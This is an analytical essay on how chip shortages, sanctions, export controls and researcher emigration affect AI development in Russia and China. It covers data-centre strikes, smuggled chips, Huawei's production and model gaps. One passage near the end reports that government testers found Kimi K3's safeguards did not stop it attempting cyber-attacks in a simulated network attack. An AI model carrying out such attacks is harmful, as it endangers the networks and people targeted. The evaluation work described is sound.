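In October 2026 Ukrainian drones began to hit Russian data centres, including some that held the country's best AI hardware. Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, had three supercomputers: Chervonenkis, Lyapunov and Galushkin. Chervonenkis was the most powerful that any Russian owner had publicly disclosed. All three are out of service indefinitely, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026). A few days later drones hit a data centre that the bank Sber was building in Balakovo. The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia’s largest Sberbank data center* (2026) describes it as the bank's largest.

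Soot from a fire can ruin chips that the flames never reach, because it conducts electricity and can cause short circuits on a circuit board. Combustion products can also corrode the connections. Yandex's data centres draw in outside air for cooling, and four specialists told the journalists that soot could have entered with it. The specialists were inferring the damage from the design of the buildings, and Yandex had started to install liquid cooling, which offers better protection, so the number of chips lost is unknown.

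The sites hit in October held roughly 11% of Russia's data-centre capacity, and full repairs could take up to six months, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Most services returned much sooner. Meduza reports that replacing damaged Nvidia chips could take years. An American company would claim on its insurance and order newer chips, but sanctions prevent Yandex from legally replacing the ones it lost.

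### Making chips in Russia

Before the war, Russia designed its own processors but did not manufacture the advanced ones. TSMC in Taiwan made almost all the processors designed by two Russian companies, MCST and Baikal Electronics (Urusov, 2023, *Vital Microchip Sanctions Will Hit Russian Computing Power Hard*). TSMC stopped deliveries soon after the invasion. According to The Russia Program, more than 300,000 finished or partly finished Baikal processors were stranded in Taiwan. Because these were general-purpose processors, losing them hurt Russia's server makers more than its AI laboratories. The halt also left the designers without a factory for any future AI chip.

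Russian chip designers could not easily switch from TSMC to another manufacturer. Each manufacturer has its own design rules, and Urusov writes that adapting a TSMC design for a different factory is only slightly easier than starting from scratch. The Chinese manufacturers SMIC and Hua Hong are unwilling to take the work because they fear American penalties. Baikal also used technology licensed from the British company Arm, and British sanctions rule out new licences.

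Russian chipmakers now aim to produce 28-nanometre chips at home by 2030. TSMC first mass-produced such chips in 2011, and American chipmakers are moving to 2 nanometres (smaller numbers mean newer generations of manufacturing). Chips made at 28 nanometres are good enough for cars, appliances and many weapons. But an AI chip made this way would need far more electricity than an H100 for the same calculation, so a Russian cluster would need many more chips and a much larger power supply to match the capacity of a cluster of H100s.

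Baikal expects to launch AI accelerators around 2029 or 2030. A former MCST employee estimated that the project would take three years and might cost 2 billion roubles ($21 million), according to Tom's Hardware's *Russian Baikal Electronics Set to Take on Nvidia with AI ASICs*. That is less than the price of 1,000 H100s, and very little for designing a competitive chip. Borrowing has been expensive. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *In Russia, the Chips are Down* describes high-tech companies whose profits could not cover their loan costs when the central bank's key rate was 21%.

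### Buying chips from China

Chinese AI chips are the more realistic replacement. Gref said in May 2026 that he hoped to run GigaChat on them, and he visited China that month to discuss access to the best ones. A person with knowledge of the talks told Reuters that they were inconclusive. Tom's Hardware considers Huawei's Ascend 950 family the most likely choice. Huawei aims to make 750,000 of one version in 2026, but ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has already committed $5.6 billion to that chip, and Alibaba and Tencent have large orders too. Chinese suppliers serve domestic customers first, so Russian firms could wait years.

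Russia still gets some chips. VTB, its second-largest bank, began installing Chinese GPUs in March 2026 for speech recognition, text analysis and generative models, and says they work well. An engineer familiar with how Russia's top supercomputers are built told T-invariant that running existing models on such chips is quite feasible but creating new ones is much harder. Most AI software is written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Karanovich told Vedomosti that Chinese chips support CUDA only partly, lack English documentation and conflict with Russian operating systems. Chinese chips will therefore probably help Russian companies use AI long before they help anyone in Russia do frontier research.

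### Building on Chinese models

Most Russian developers have responded to the shortage by building on open-weight Chinese models. They download a model's parameters, continue training it on Russian text, and then fine-tune it. Yandex says in its documentation that training its Alice AI model from Alibaba's Qwen3-235B took about a tenth of the time that starting from random parameters would have taken. T-Bank, a large online bank that also builds on Qwen, says this approach saves up to 90% of the cost, according to The Russia Program. Novaya Gazeta Europe's tests also traced models from the telecoms company MTS and the online retailer Wildberries to Qwen.

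GigaChat was the only major Russian model that the newspaper did not trace to Qwen, but the Russia Program mentions reports that Sber's models are also Chinese ones with extra training. The Moscow Times (2025) wrote that DeepSeek's code forms the basis for GigaChat MAX. That claim and the newspaper's finding could both be true, because a developer can copy a model's design or code and still train the parameters from scratch. Sber's developers admit that DeepSeek V3 inspired them. *GigaChat Family* credits eight people with pre-training work. This is consistent with training from scratch but does not prove it, because continuing to train a Chinese model takes a similar team. GigaChat is probably a Russian-trained model with a largely Chinese design.

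Yandex used to train its large models from scratch, including YaLM, a 100-billion-parameter model it published in 2022. Sanctions may not fully explain its later shift to relying on Qwen. Companies that can buy all the chips they want also adapt Qwen, because it is good and free.

A team that adapts an existing model keeps many useful skills, because it still has to collect Russian data, fine-tune, run reinforcement learning, test the results and serve the model cheaply to customers. But it loses practice in pre-training, which includes choosing the data mixture, testing new designs and predicting from small runs whether a large one will work. These skills fade without use, and published papers leave out much of the detail. The team also inherits the original developer's political and technical choices, often without knowing what they were.

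Sber kept training its models from scratch, and at first their quality suffered. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, noted in *Import AI 417* that GigaChat's open-weight models scored significantly worse than Qwen 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. He also distrusted the scores of Sber's closed models. On one coding test, the score rose from 0.378 for the open model to 0.871 for the best closed one, which he called improbable. GigaChat 3.5 and 4 have since come much closer to good Chinese models, at least in Sber's own tests. Evidently, one rich company can train models from scratch under sanctions.

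Russian customers increasingly use the Chinese models directly. Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026) reports that Yandex's own models processed only 54% of the text on its business platform in the first half of 2026, while Qwen processed 21.2% and DeepSeek 13.5%. Some of that 54% probably went through Yandex models that began as Qwen.

### Have sanctions made Russia self-reliant?

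Many Russian officials say that isolation has forced the country to build its own technology. Sergey Boyarsky, head of the State Duma's committee on information policy, named China, the United States and Russia as the three countries in the AI race. Ruslan Yunusov, a co-founder of the Russian Quantum Center, similarly said that Russia was one of three nations with a full set of IT capabilities. T-invariant's *“Sovereign” Means Military* (2025) calls this debatable.

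Gateway House, an Indian foreign-policy institute, accepts that Russia is not a global contender but makes the argument with examples. It cites GigaChat, YandexGPT, a Russian "neuromorphic" chip called Altai, a medical AI platform in 2,000 hospitals, and a figure that more than 52% of large Russian organisations are introducing AI. The hospital platform and the 52% figure are evidence of AI use rather than research capacity. Altai is no substitute for an H100, because neuromorphic chips imitate networks of nerve cells and suit low-power recognition tasks. Yandex now builds on Qwen. GigaChat is the remaining example, and it is a real achievement.

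Sber greatly increased its spending on chatbots after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, according to Mironenko's sources, as did developers in many countries without sanctions. Sanctions probably still contributed to GigaChat's development, although they also made it harder to train. With American models hard to pay for and American cloud companies gone, Sber had a more protected home market, and the government had a stronger reason to want a Russian model. Without the war, Sber might have decided that licensing an American model was cheaper.

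Isolation has not made Russian AI less dependent on foreign technology. Most accelerators sold in Russia are still Nvidia's, the most likely replacements are Chinese, and most of the leading models started in China. The pattern is similar for older software. In a 2024 survey by the Russian firm K2 Cyber Security, 30% of companies said that "import substitution" had in practice meant replacing Western software with Chinese, according to The Russia Program.

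Dependence on Chinese models is less risky than dependence on foreign chips or clouds. Alibaba cannot switch off a copy of Qwen that is already on a Russian server, whereas Microsoft and Oracle withdrew within months in 2022. Alibaba could still stop publishing new versions, and that risk becomes more serious as Russian developers lose practice in pre-training.

Russia does best in areas of AI that need little computing power. Buksha considers Russia competitive in military AI, especially in drones that navigate by comparing camera images with stored satellite pictures. Each drone needs only one small processor, so a smuggler can carry enough for hundreds of drones. But the chips Buksha names for these drones, Nvidia's Jetson and AMD's Zynq, are American.

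## Whether chip controls have slowed China

Russia lost its chip imports while researchers and investors were also leaving, and it had no advanced chip factories of its own. China is a harder test of export controls because it has a large chip industry, led by the designer Huawei and the manufacturer SMIC. It also has capital, including a state venture fund of about $138 billion for AI, chips and quantum computing, according to King's College London's *Will China win the AI race?* Its researchers write 23.2% of the world's AI publications, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). If the controls have slowed even China, a chip shortage can hold a country back by itself; otherwise, Russia's other problems probably held it back more than its chip shortage did.

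The case for the controls depends on four premises: they reduce China's compute, less compute means weaker models, Chinese chips cannot fill the gap in time, and the delay is worth its drawbacks. Someone can accept the first three and still oppose the controls.

### How much compute China has

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and their share had fallen over time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. That figure excludes smuggled chips, which made up about a third of China's total by the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). With smuggled chips included, China had a little under 2 million H100-equivalents, only slightly more than OpenAI was using at the time.

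China's largest data centres are small too. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

These figures do not prove that the controls caused the shortage. What Chinese buyers got for their money is better evidence. They imported almost $18 billion worth of Nvidia's H20, a slowed-down chip for the Chinese market, between its launch in 2024 and the licence requirement of April 2025. Epoch AI counts those chips as about 220,000 H100-equivalents. At $30,000 to $40,000 each, the same money would have bought 450,000 to 600,000 H100s, so the controls deprived these buyers of more than half of the computing power they could have had. The loss was smaller for running finished models, which the H20 does well. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute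 Does China Have?* warns that counting operations per second is an incomplete measure for similar reasons.

The main rival explanation is that Chinese AI companies have less money. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, according to The Next Web, though those totals exclude China's state funds. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Kyle Chan, an analyst of Chinese technology, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that both export controls and limited capital keep Chinese laboratories, especially start-ups, short of compute. These two causes are hard to separate, because a laboratory without enough chips cannot serve many paying customers. But even without controls, China would probably have bought far fewer chips than the United States.

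Beijing is also responsible for some of the shortage. A day after Washington cleared the H200 for sale in January 2026, Chinese customs officers reportedly received orders to block it, according to Tom's Hardware. The Institute for Progress reports that Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s by early March, when it reportedly halted production to wait for Beijing's approval. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so that batch would have added roughly a fifth to China's legal stock. Nvidia has since chosen to stop these sales.

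### Smuggled and rented chips

Diversion of chips to China weakens the claim that controls reduce the country's compute, but nobody knows by how much. Fortune (2026) describes a growing list of smuggling prosecutions. In the largest, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, though the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rented chips to Chinese customers, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia found about 86,000 when it checked Megaspeed's sites. Courts have not yet ruled on most of these allegations.

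Trade statistics also suggest large flows. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI. Mistakes in customs declarations could explain part of the difference.

Three groups have estimated how many chips have been smuggled into China. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At that median, smuggled chips made up 10% of the training compute China acquired that year, but the share could be from 1% to 40% (CNAS 2025). An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's median for the same period is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000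 to 1.6 million.

The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch borrowed part of the CNAS model. All three also have to guess how much smuggling goes undetected. Publicly alleged cases add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch says investigators may have found anywhere from a tenth to four-fifths of what was diverted. At the top of Epoch's range, smuggled chips would provide most of China's AI compute.

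Rented computing is even harder to count. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts it at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is hard to believe, because Chinese companies would have to rent more than half of the 16 million that the main American cloud providers own. But even the lower figure would add about a third to the compute inside China. The American rule of November 2026 restricts this rental, so it could affect Chinese laboratories more than another round of controls on chip sales would.

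On this evidence the controls have reduced China's compute substantially, though smugglers and cloud companies have made up a good part of the loss.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Published comparisons put the best Chinese models anywhere from almost level to more than a year behind. They disagree partly because they measure the gap in different units.

Stanford's *AI Index* for 2026 puts the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%, and Stanford HAI concludes that it "has closed almost completely". The 2.7% appears to be the models' 39-point difference on Arena, a website that scores models by user votes, divided by the Chinese model's score of 1,464. But the zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would not change any votes, but it would reduce the percentage to 1.6%.

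Percentages are more useful for following a trend. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the AI gap between the US and China at a record low of 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October it was around 3%, according to the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

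The gap is easier to interpret in months, measured as the time since the best American model scored what the best Chinese model scores now. On an index that Epoch AI builds from many tests, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap varying between four and fourteen months. Epoch AI (2026) found that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have been only four months behind closed ones on average since January 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated the gap for open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

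CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found a wider gap. In April 2026 it tested V4 Pro, the flagship model of the Chinese company DeepSeek, and placed it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI 2026). DeepSeek had presented V4 as roughly level with the American models of that spring. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, CAISI considered it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old, and thought the gap was growing. There is reason for some caution because CAISI belongs to the same department as the office that writes the export controls, but it used private tests, which a developer cannot prepare for.

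The best evidence that the gap between Chinese and American models has nearly closed is Kimi K3, released in July 2026 by the Beijing company Moonshot AI. In Arena's tests, it beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, which produces the visible part of websites. It also finished ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in the broader text ranking, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

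A week later the British and American testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published very different results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. On another test, with 41 real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never took full control of a target, while the best models did so for 20 flaws on average. The assessment is preliminary and included few tests, but a model can be close to the frontier at designing web pages and still be far from it at long, difficult technical work.

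Distillation may explain the contrast. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on a stronger model's answers, which gives it some of the stronger model's ability without repeating the research. The new model learns most about the tasks those answers cover. The White House and the leading American laboratories accuse Chinese companies of illicit distillation on a large scale. If they are right, the gap in models understates the gap in research capacity, and the gap in models could widen if American companies block distillation. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that Chinese models may fall nine months behind, partly because of a crackdown on distillation.

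Public models may be the wrong ones to compare. Tang Jie, chief scientist of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, warned that the gap "may in fact be widening" because American companies keep many of their models private, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

### What DeepSeek's shortage has done to it

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, says that China trails the United States by six to eighteen months because it lacks computing power, not talent (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*). He told investors that DeepSeek's compute can support only models on the order of ten billion parameters (TechNews, 2026, *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達，美中差距只在算力*). He presumably meant the parameters a model uses for each piece of text, since DeepSeek's models are far larger in total. DeepSeek's conduct supports his account, though a founder talking to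 investors has a motive to blame a shortage that money might relieve.

DeepSeek has admitted that it cannot offer V4 Pro to most customers because it lacks the chips, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. A company has little reason to invent such a problem with its main product. DeepSeek's technical report on V4 also does not name the chips used for training, although its report on V3 did. American officials say that DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. If they are right, a developer short of legal chips still came within eight months of the frontier, but it needed banned American hardware to do so.

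The shortage has therefore clearly limited how many people can use DeepSeek's best model. Its effect on the model's quality is harder to measure, because better methods can partly make up for a lack of chips.

### Algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of ability that a developer gets from a given amount of compute. It improves when researchers find ways to reach the same result with fewer operations. A common approximation for the cost of pre-training is

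operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × tokens of training text,

where a token is a word or part of a word. The 6 covers roughly two operations per parameter to make each prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards.

Developers can train a model with less computation by using only some of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, does this with a design called a "mixture of experts". Its 671 billion parameters are split into many groups, and each token goes through only a few groups, or about 37 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pre-training took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24, operations. Sending every token through all 671 billion parameters would have taken about 18 times as many. The real reduction is smaller, because a model that used all its parameters each time would also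 have learned more from each token.

Developers can also choose better training text, so that a model learns as much from fewer tokens. They can calculate with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which doubles the speed of an H100, and they can write software that leaves chips idle less often. These last two methods let the same chips finish sooner without reducing the number of operations. All these gains multiply, so a team that halves the parameters used per token, halves the tokens and doubles the speed of each operation finishes in an eighth of the time.

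*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper that argues against the race to loosen AI rules, treats DeepSeek's success with restricted chips as proof that better algorithms can overcome hardware limits. V3 and its successor R1 ran on Nvidia's H800, as *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) points out. Nvidia designed the H800 with slower connections between chips to comply with the first American controls, but it calculated as fast as an H100. DeepSeek's engineers cleverly worked around the slower connections, but they did not have to make up for slow processors. V3 is therefore better evidence that the first controls were badly designed than that chips don't matter.

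Efficiency gains also help the side with more chips. Suppose an American laboratory has 100 units of compute, a Chinese one has 10, and somebody publishes a method that triples what each unit can do. If both use it, they have the equivalent of 300 and 30 units. The Chinese laboratory can train models it could not have trained before, but it is still behind by a factor of ten. American laboratories can also copy the many methods that DeepSeek publishes, while keeping many of their own secret.

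A laboratory with more compute is also likely to find more of these methods, because it can run more experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* observes that many of the most notable innovations, including modern language models, scaling laws (formulas that predict how a model improves with size) and reasoning models, came from the organisations with the most compute. Researchers with little compute have a stronger motive to save it, but they can run fewer experiments to find out how.

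What efficiency does for the poorer side is shorten the wait. Suppose that ability depends only on compute multiplied by efficiency, that both sides use the same methods, and that one side has *R* times as much compute. If compute times efficiency grows by a factor of *G* each year, the poorer side reaches the richer side's present level after

log *R* / log *G* years.

The United States has about seven times China's compute, according to the customs-based figures. If efficiency triples each year while the world's AI computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold, *G* is 7.5 and the lag is just under twelve months. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the lag is about nine months.

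The measured gaps of four to eight months are shorter than the calculated gap. Distillation, rented chips or skill could account for the difference. Another possible explanation is that American companies spend much of their compute on serving customers and divide the rest among several competing laboratories. The calculation is too crude to distinguish between these explanations, but it shows how a country with a seventh of the compute can stay within a year of the frontier. It also shows why a steady gap in months can be misleading, since the same eight months contain more progress when the field moves faster.

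### Chips made in China

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series, and SMIC manufactures most of the newest ones. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, almost double its 2025 output, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million chips. The gap in total computing power is wider than the gap in chip numbers because each Ascend is much weaker than an Nvidia chip.

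| 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Combined computing power, in H100-equivalents | 0.88 million | 23 million |
| Speed of a leading chip on 4-bit numbers (trillion operations a second) | 2,000 | 13,500 |
| Memory speed of the same chip (terabytes a second) | 4 | 8 |
| Approximate price of the same chip | $20,000 (assumed) | $40,000 |
| Transistors per square millimetre, newest process | 113 million | 224 million |

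The middle rows compare Huawei's Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's B300. In the 8-bit arithmetic common in training, the 950DT is about half as fast as an H100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2022.

SMIC is behind because it cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. It uses older machines to build up fine patterns in several passes, which is slow and expensive and produces more defective chips. Epoch AI expects China's own advanced lithography machines to arrive after 2030.

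High-bandwidth memory, which keeps a fast processor supplied with data, is the tighter limit for now. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks of it before American controls on it took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips, only about 240,000 have high-bandwidth memory made in China. Another 750,000 use slower memory and are suited to the stage in which a model processes a user's prompt, but not to training. If Huawei relied only on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

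Smuggled memory would help Huawei produce more computing power, but even if the company obtained ten times its domestic supply this way in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would produce only about 11% as much as Nvidia.

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by joining more of them together. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 chips, where Nvidia's standard rack connects 72, and a version with 8,192 is due at the end of 2026. In the larger system, data often has to cross several shared links to reach a distant chip, so performance depends heavily on the software that divides up the work. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's.

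DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. This is about the closest thing the debate has to a controlled experiment, because the same laboratory changed only its chips. However, it was a single attempt on older hardware.

Since then Chinese chips have taken over more of the work, starting with the easier parts. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reports that by June 2026 they could handle the later refining of a DeepSeek model, but Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with full training. On 1 December DeepSeek released the software it uses to run models on Ascend chips, so other companies need not write their own, according to *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources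 inference code* (Chu, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. Liang also wants to train on domestic chips, and two people say in The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* that he expected Huawei to deliver training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026.

Optimists about Chinese chips can point to Huawei's plan to stack layers of circuits on top of each other. Huawei says that within five years this will give its chips the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process, about three years after TSMC reaches it. Tom's Hardware notes that China has also reportedly obtained one of the advanced lithography machines that the controls were meant to keep out. Nvidia's total output may also be the wrong comparison, because Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents for 2026 are more than SpaceXAI's whole supply at the end of 2025. If the Chinese government gave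 all of them to one laboratory, that laboratory would have computing power on the scale of what an American frontier developer had a year earlier. In practice, ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and others share the chips, and half of them are unsuited to training.

Whether Chinese chips can fill the gap in time depends on how long the competition lasts. In Epoch's optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of Nvidia's expected output in 2028. That would be too late if the most important advances in AI come before 2030. If the competition lasts until 2040, nobody can say with much confidence that China's chip industry will still be behind.

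### Do the controls help China's chipmakers?

Critics say the controls speed up the Chinese chip industry they were meant to slow. A Chinese AI company that can buy Nvidia chips has little reason to put up with Huawei's software. When Nvidia chips are unavailable, Huawei gets a captive market, and engineers at China's best laboratories help it find faults. Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips this year.

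Mishel Kondi, an analyst at the security research group C4ADS, replied in Tom's Hardware that Beijing announced Made in China 2025, its plan for technological self-sufficiency, in 2015, years before the chip controls. Beijing's refusal to admit H200s supports her, since it suggests that the government would protect Huawei's market even if Washington allowed every sale. But the controls could still have sped up the plan. DeepSeek tried Huawei's Ascend chips and returned to Nvidia as soon as they failed, and it would probably not have tried them so early if Nvidia chips had been plentiful.

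The ban on finished chips sends customers to Huawei, but the controls on lithography machines and memory keep it from supplying them. Lifting the machine and memory controls while keeping the chip ban would therefore help Huawei.

There is little statistical research on how the controls affect companies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies that found no evidence that the controls harmed innovation. The affected companies spent more on research and filed more patents, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* takes as a sign that the controls made them more competitive.

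That conclusion goes too far. Thirty companies is a small sample, and China was increasing its subsidies to chipmakers in the same years, which would raise research spending and patents with or without controls. A company that has to redesign a product because it can no longer buy a foreign part will also spend more on research, and may end up with a worse product. Patent counts are also a poor measure of how close a country is to the frontier. China files 69.7% of the world's AI patents, according to The Next Web, but its best models trail the leading ones by months. Because the study covers chip companies, it doesn't show whether AI laboratories do better or worse research under the controls.

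### Lost sales and open models

American chipmakers say that sales to China pay for research that keeps them ahead. The $18 billion of H20s shows how large those sales can be. For now, though, Nvidia can sell nearly everything it makes. In October 2025 it reported expected orders of $500 billion for 2025 and 2026, and by March 2026 its chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, expected at least $1 trillion, according to the Institute for Progress. When Nvidia paused H200 production for China, it moved the capacity to newer chips for American customers. A ban costs Nvidia little research money as long as other buyers are waiting, but it would cost more in a slump.

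A less obvious drawback is that the controls may encourage Chinese companies to publish their models. A laboratory that lacks the chips to serve customers gains little by keeping its model's parameters secret. If it publishes them, other people can run the model on their own hardware, and the laboratory still gains users and a reputation. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) contrasts American laboratories' bet on superior hardware with the open strategy of China, which it describes as "constrained to some extent" by export controls.

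Chip scarcity is probably only part of the reason Chinese labs publish their models. Meta published its Llama models when it had plenty of chips. Also, foreign customers who would not send data to a Chinese server may be willing to download a Chinese model.

Open models spread abilities that the controls are meant to keep from adversaries. Russia's developers, who cannot buy the chips to catch up, build on Alibaba's Qwen. When UK AISI and CAISI tested K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyber-attacks, and it completed all 32 steps of a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. Nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have downloaded it, which UK AISI calls "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder.

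### What a few months are worth

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, which former State Department official Chris McGuire wrote in response to the decision to sell H200s to China, argues for keeping the controls because Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia. Huawei can't supply as much computing power as Chinese laboratories want, so American sales add to what China has instead of mostly taking business from Huawei. Epoch's production figures support McGuire on this point.

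The value of the delay depends on what the leading side does with it. If the best American models can find software flaws that Chinese models will find eight months later, companies have eight months to fix those flaws before an open-weight model can exploit them. If companies don't fix them, the delay achieves little. The same applies to safety research that a government hopes to finish before its rivals catch up.

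The formula also gives a rough estimate of how changes in the controls would affect the lag. With a yearly growth factor of 7.5, halving China's compute would add about four months to its lag, and doubling it would remove about four months, however much compute China has now. To add a year to the lag, a government would have to cut China's compute to about an eighth of its current level.

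## How the emigration of researchers weakens a country's AI research

A country suffers brain drain when more skilled people leave than return or arrive from abroad. If 1,000 researchers emigrate, 600 of them later come back and 150 foreigners settle in the country, the lasting loss is 250, though news reports usually give only the number who emigrated.

That number includes many people who are away only temporarily. Even the United States, which gains the most from other countries' students, later loses some of them, as *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (2025) found. A student who earns a doctorate in California and then joins a laboratory in Seoul strengthens South Korea's research.

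Remote work lets people live in one country and work for an employer in another. An engineer in Moscow who writes code for a German company is lost to Russian laboratories without having emigrated, while an engineer who has moved to Tbilisi may still work for Sber. A country can also run short of researchers because foreigners stop coming, and persuading its own citizens to stay would not solve that problem. According to The Moscow Times (2024), foreigners' share of the scholars working in Russia fell from 7% in 2021 to 2%.

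Most studies of researchers' migration track the affiliations that authors list on their papers. *Frontlines and faultlines* (Ding, 2026) counts Russian scholars as departed only if they have cut every link with Russian institutions. This misses people who live in Berlin but still list a Moscow institute, so the figures are a lower bound. The problem is worse in AI, where the departures that matter most to frontier research are the hardest to count, because someone who joins OpenAI and stops publishing disappears from the data.

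### Why a few departures can matter more than thousands

Training a large model takes a lot of knowledge that nobody writes down. When a training run starts to go wrong, someone has to decide quickly whether to restart from an earlier save, change the settings or remove bad data, and a wrong choice can waste weeks of computing on thousands of chips. People learn to make these decisions mostly by working next to others who have done it. When a country's few experienced researchers leave, they are no longer there to teach the next team, which has to repeat expensive mistakes.

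The economist Michael Kremer's "O-ring" theory, cited in *Digital Traces of Brain Drain* (Wachs, 2022), describes work in which one failed task can ruin the whole product. It is named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Suppose a training run needs ten specialised tasks to go right, each done by a different expert who succeeds 95% of the time. The whole run then succeeds with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%. If one expert leaves and the replacement succeeds only half the time, that probability falls to about 32%. A company that loses one of a hundred data labellers, by contrast, loses about 1% of its labelled data.

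Frontier teams seem to depend on small groups. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, counted 223 authors on the first five papers from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Only 31 had worked on all five. The paper on R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, lists 18 core contributors out of 194. Sber credits eight people with pre-training its earlier GigaChat models. If four of them emigrated, national statistics would barely change, but Sber's work could be set back by many months.

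A company can sometimes recover from losing its researchers but still fall behind. Many of the people who built Kandinsky, Sber's image generator, left Russia soon after its launch in 2022. One of them joked that almost all of Russia's best specialists in the field had ended up in one rented apartment in Yerevan, according to *As DeepSeek Rises, Russia Falls Behind On AI* (Dobrynin, 2025). Sber must have found or trained other people, because Kandinsky had reached version 6.5 by November 2026, but the company lost its place near the front of the field. An expert close to Sber's team told Dobrynin that Russia had once had a chance to be among the world leaders in image generation, though the chip shortage hurt that chance as well.

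### How many people Russia has lost

Before the war, Russia's exchange of researchers with other countries was roughly balanced. A 2021 study of publication records found that arrivals had matched or exceeded departures since 2009, according to Research Professional News' *Early evidence indicates a significant increase in the number of researchers fleeing*. But the AI field was already short of staff. Only about 64% of Russian AI specialists were satisfied with their working conditions in a 2021 government poll, according to Defense One's *Russia’s Artificial Intelligence Boom May Not Survive the War*.

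The best-known figure for wartime emigration from Russia's IT sector comes from Maksut Shadayev, the minister for digital development. He told parliament in December 2022 that 100,000 IT specialists, about 10% of the total, had left, and that 80% of them still worked for Russian companies, according to Interfax's *About 100,000 IT specialists left Russia in 2022* (2022). By his figures, Russian employers had lost about 20,000 people at that point.

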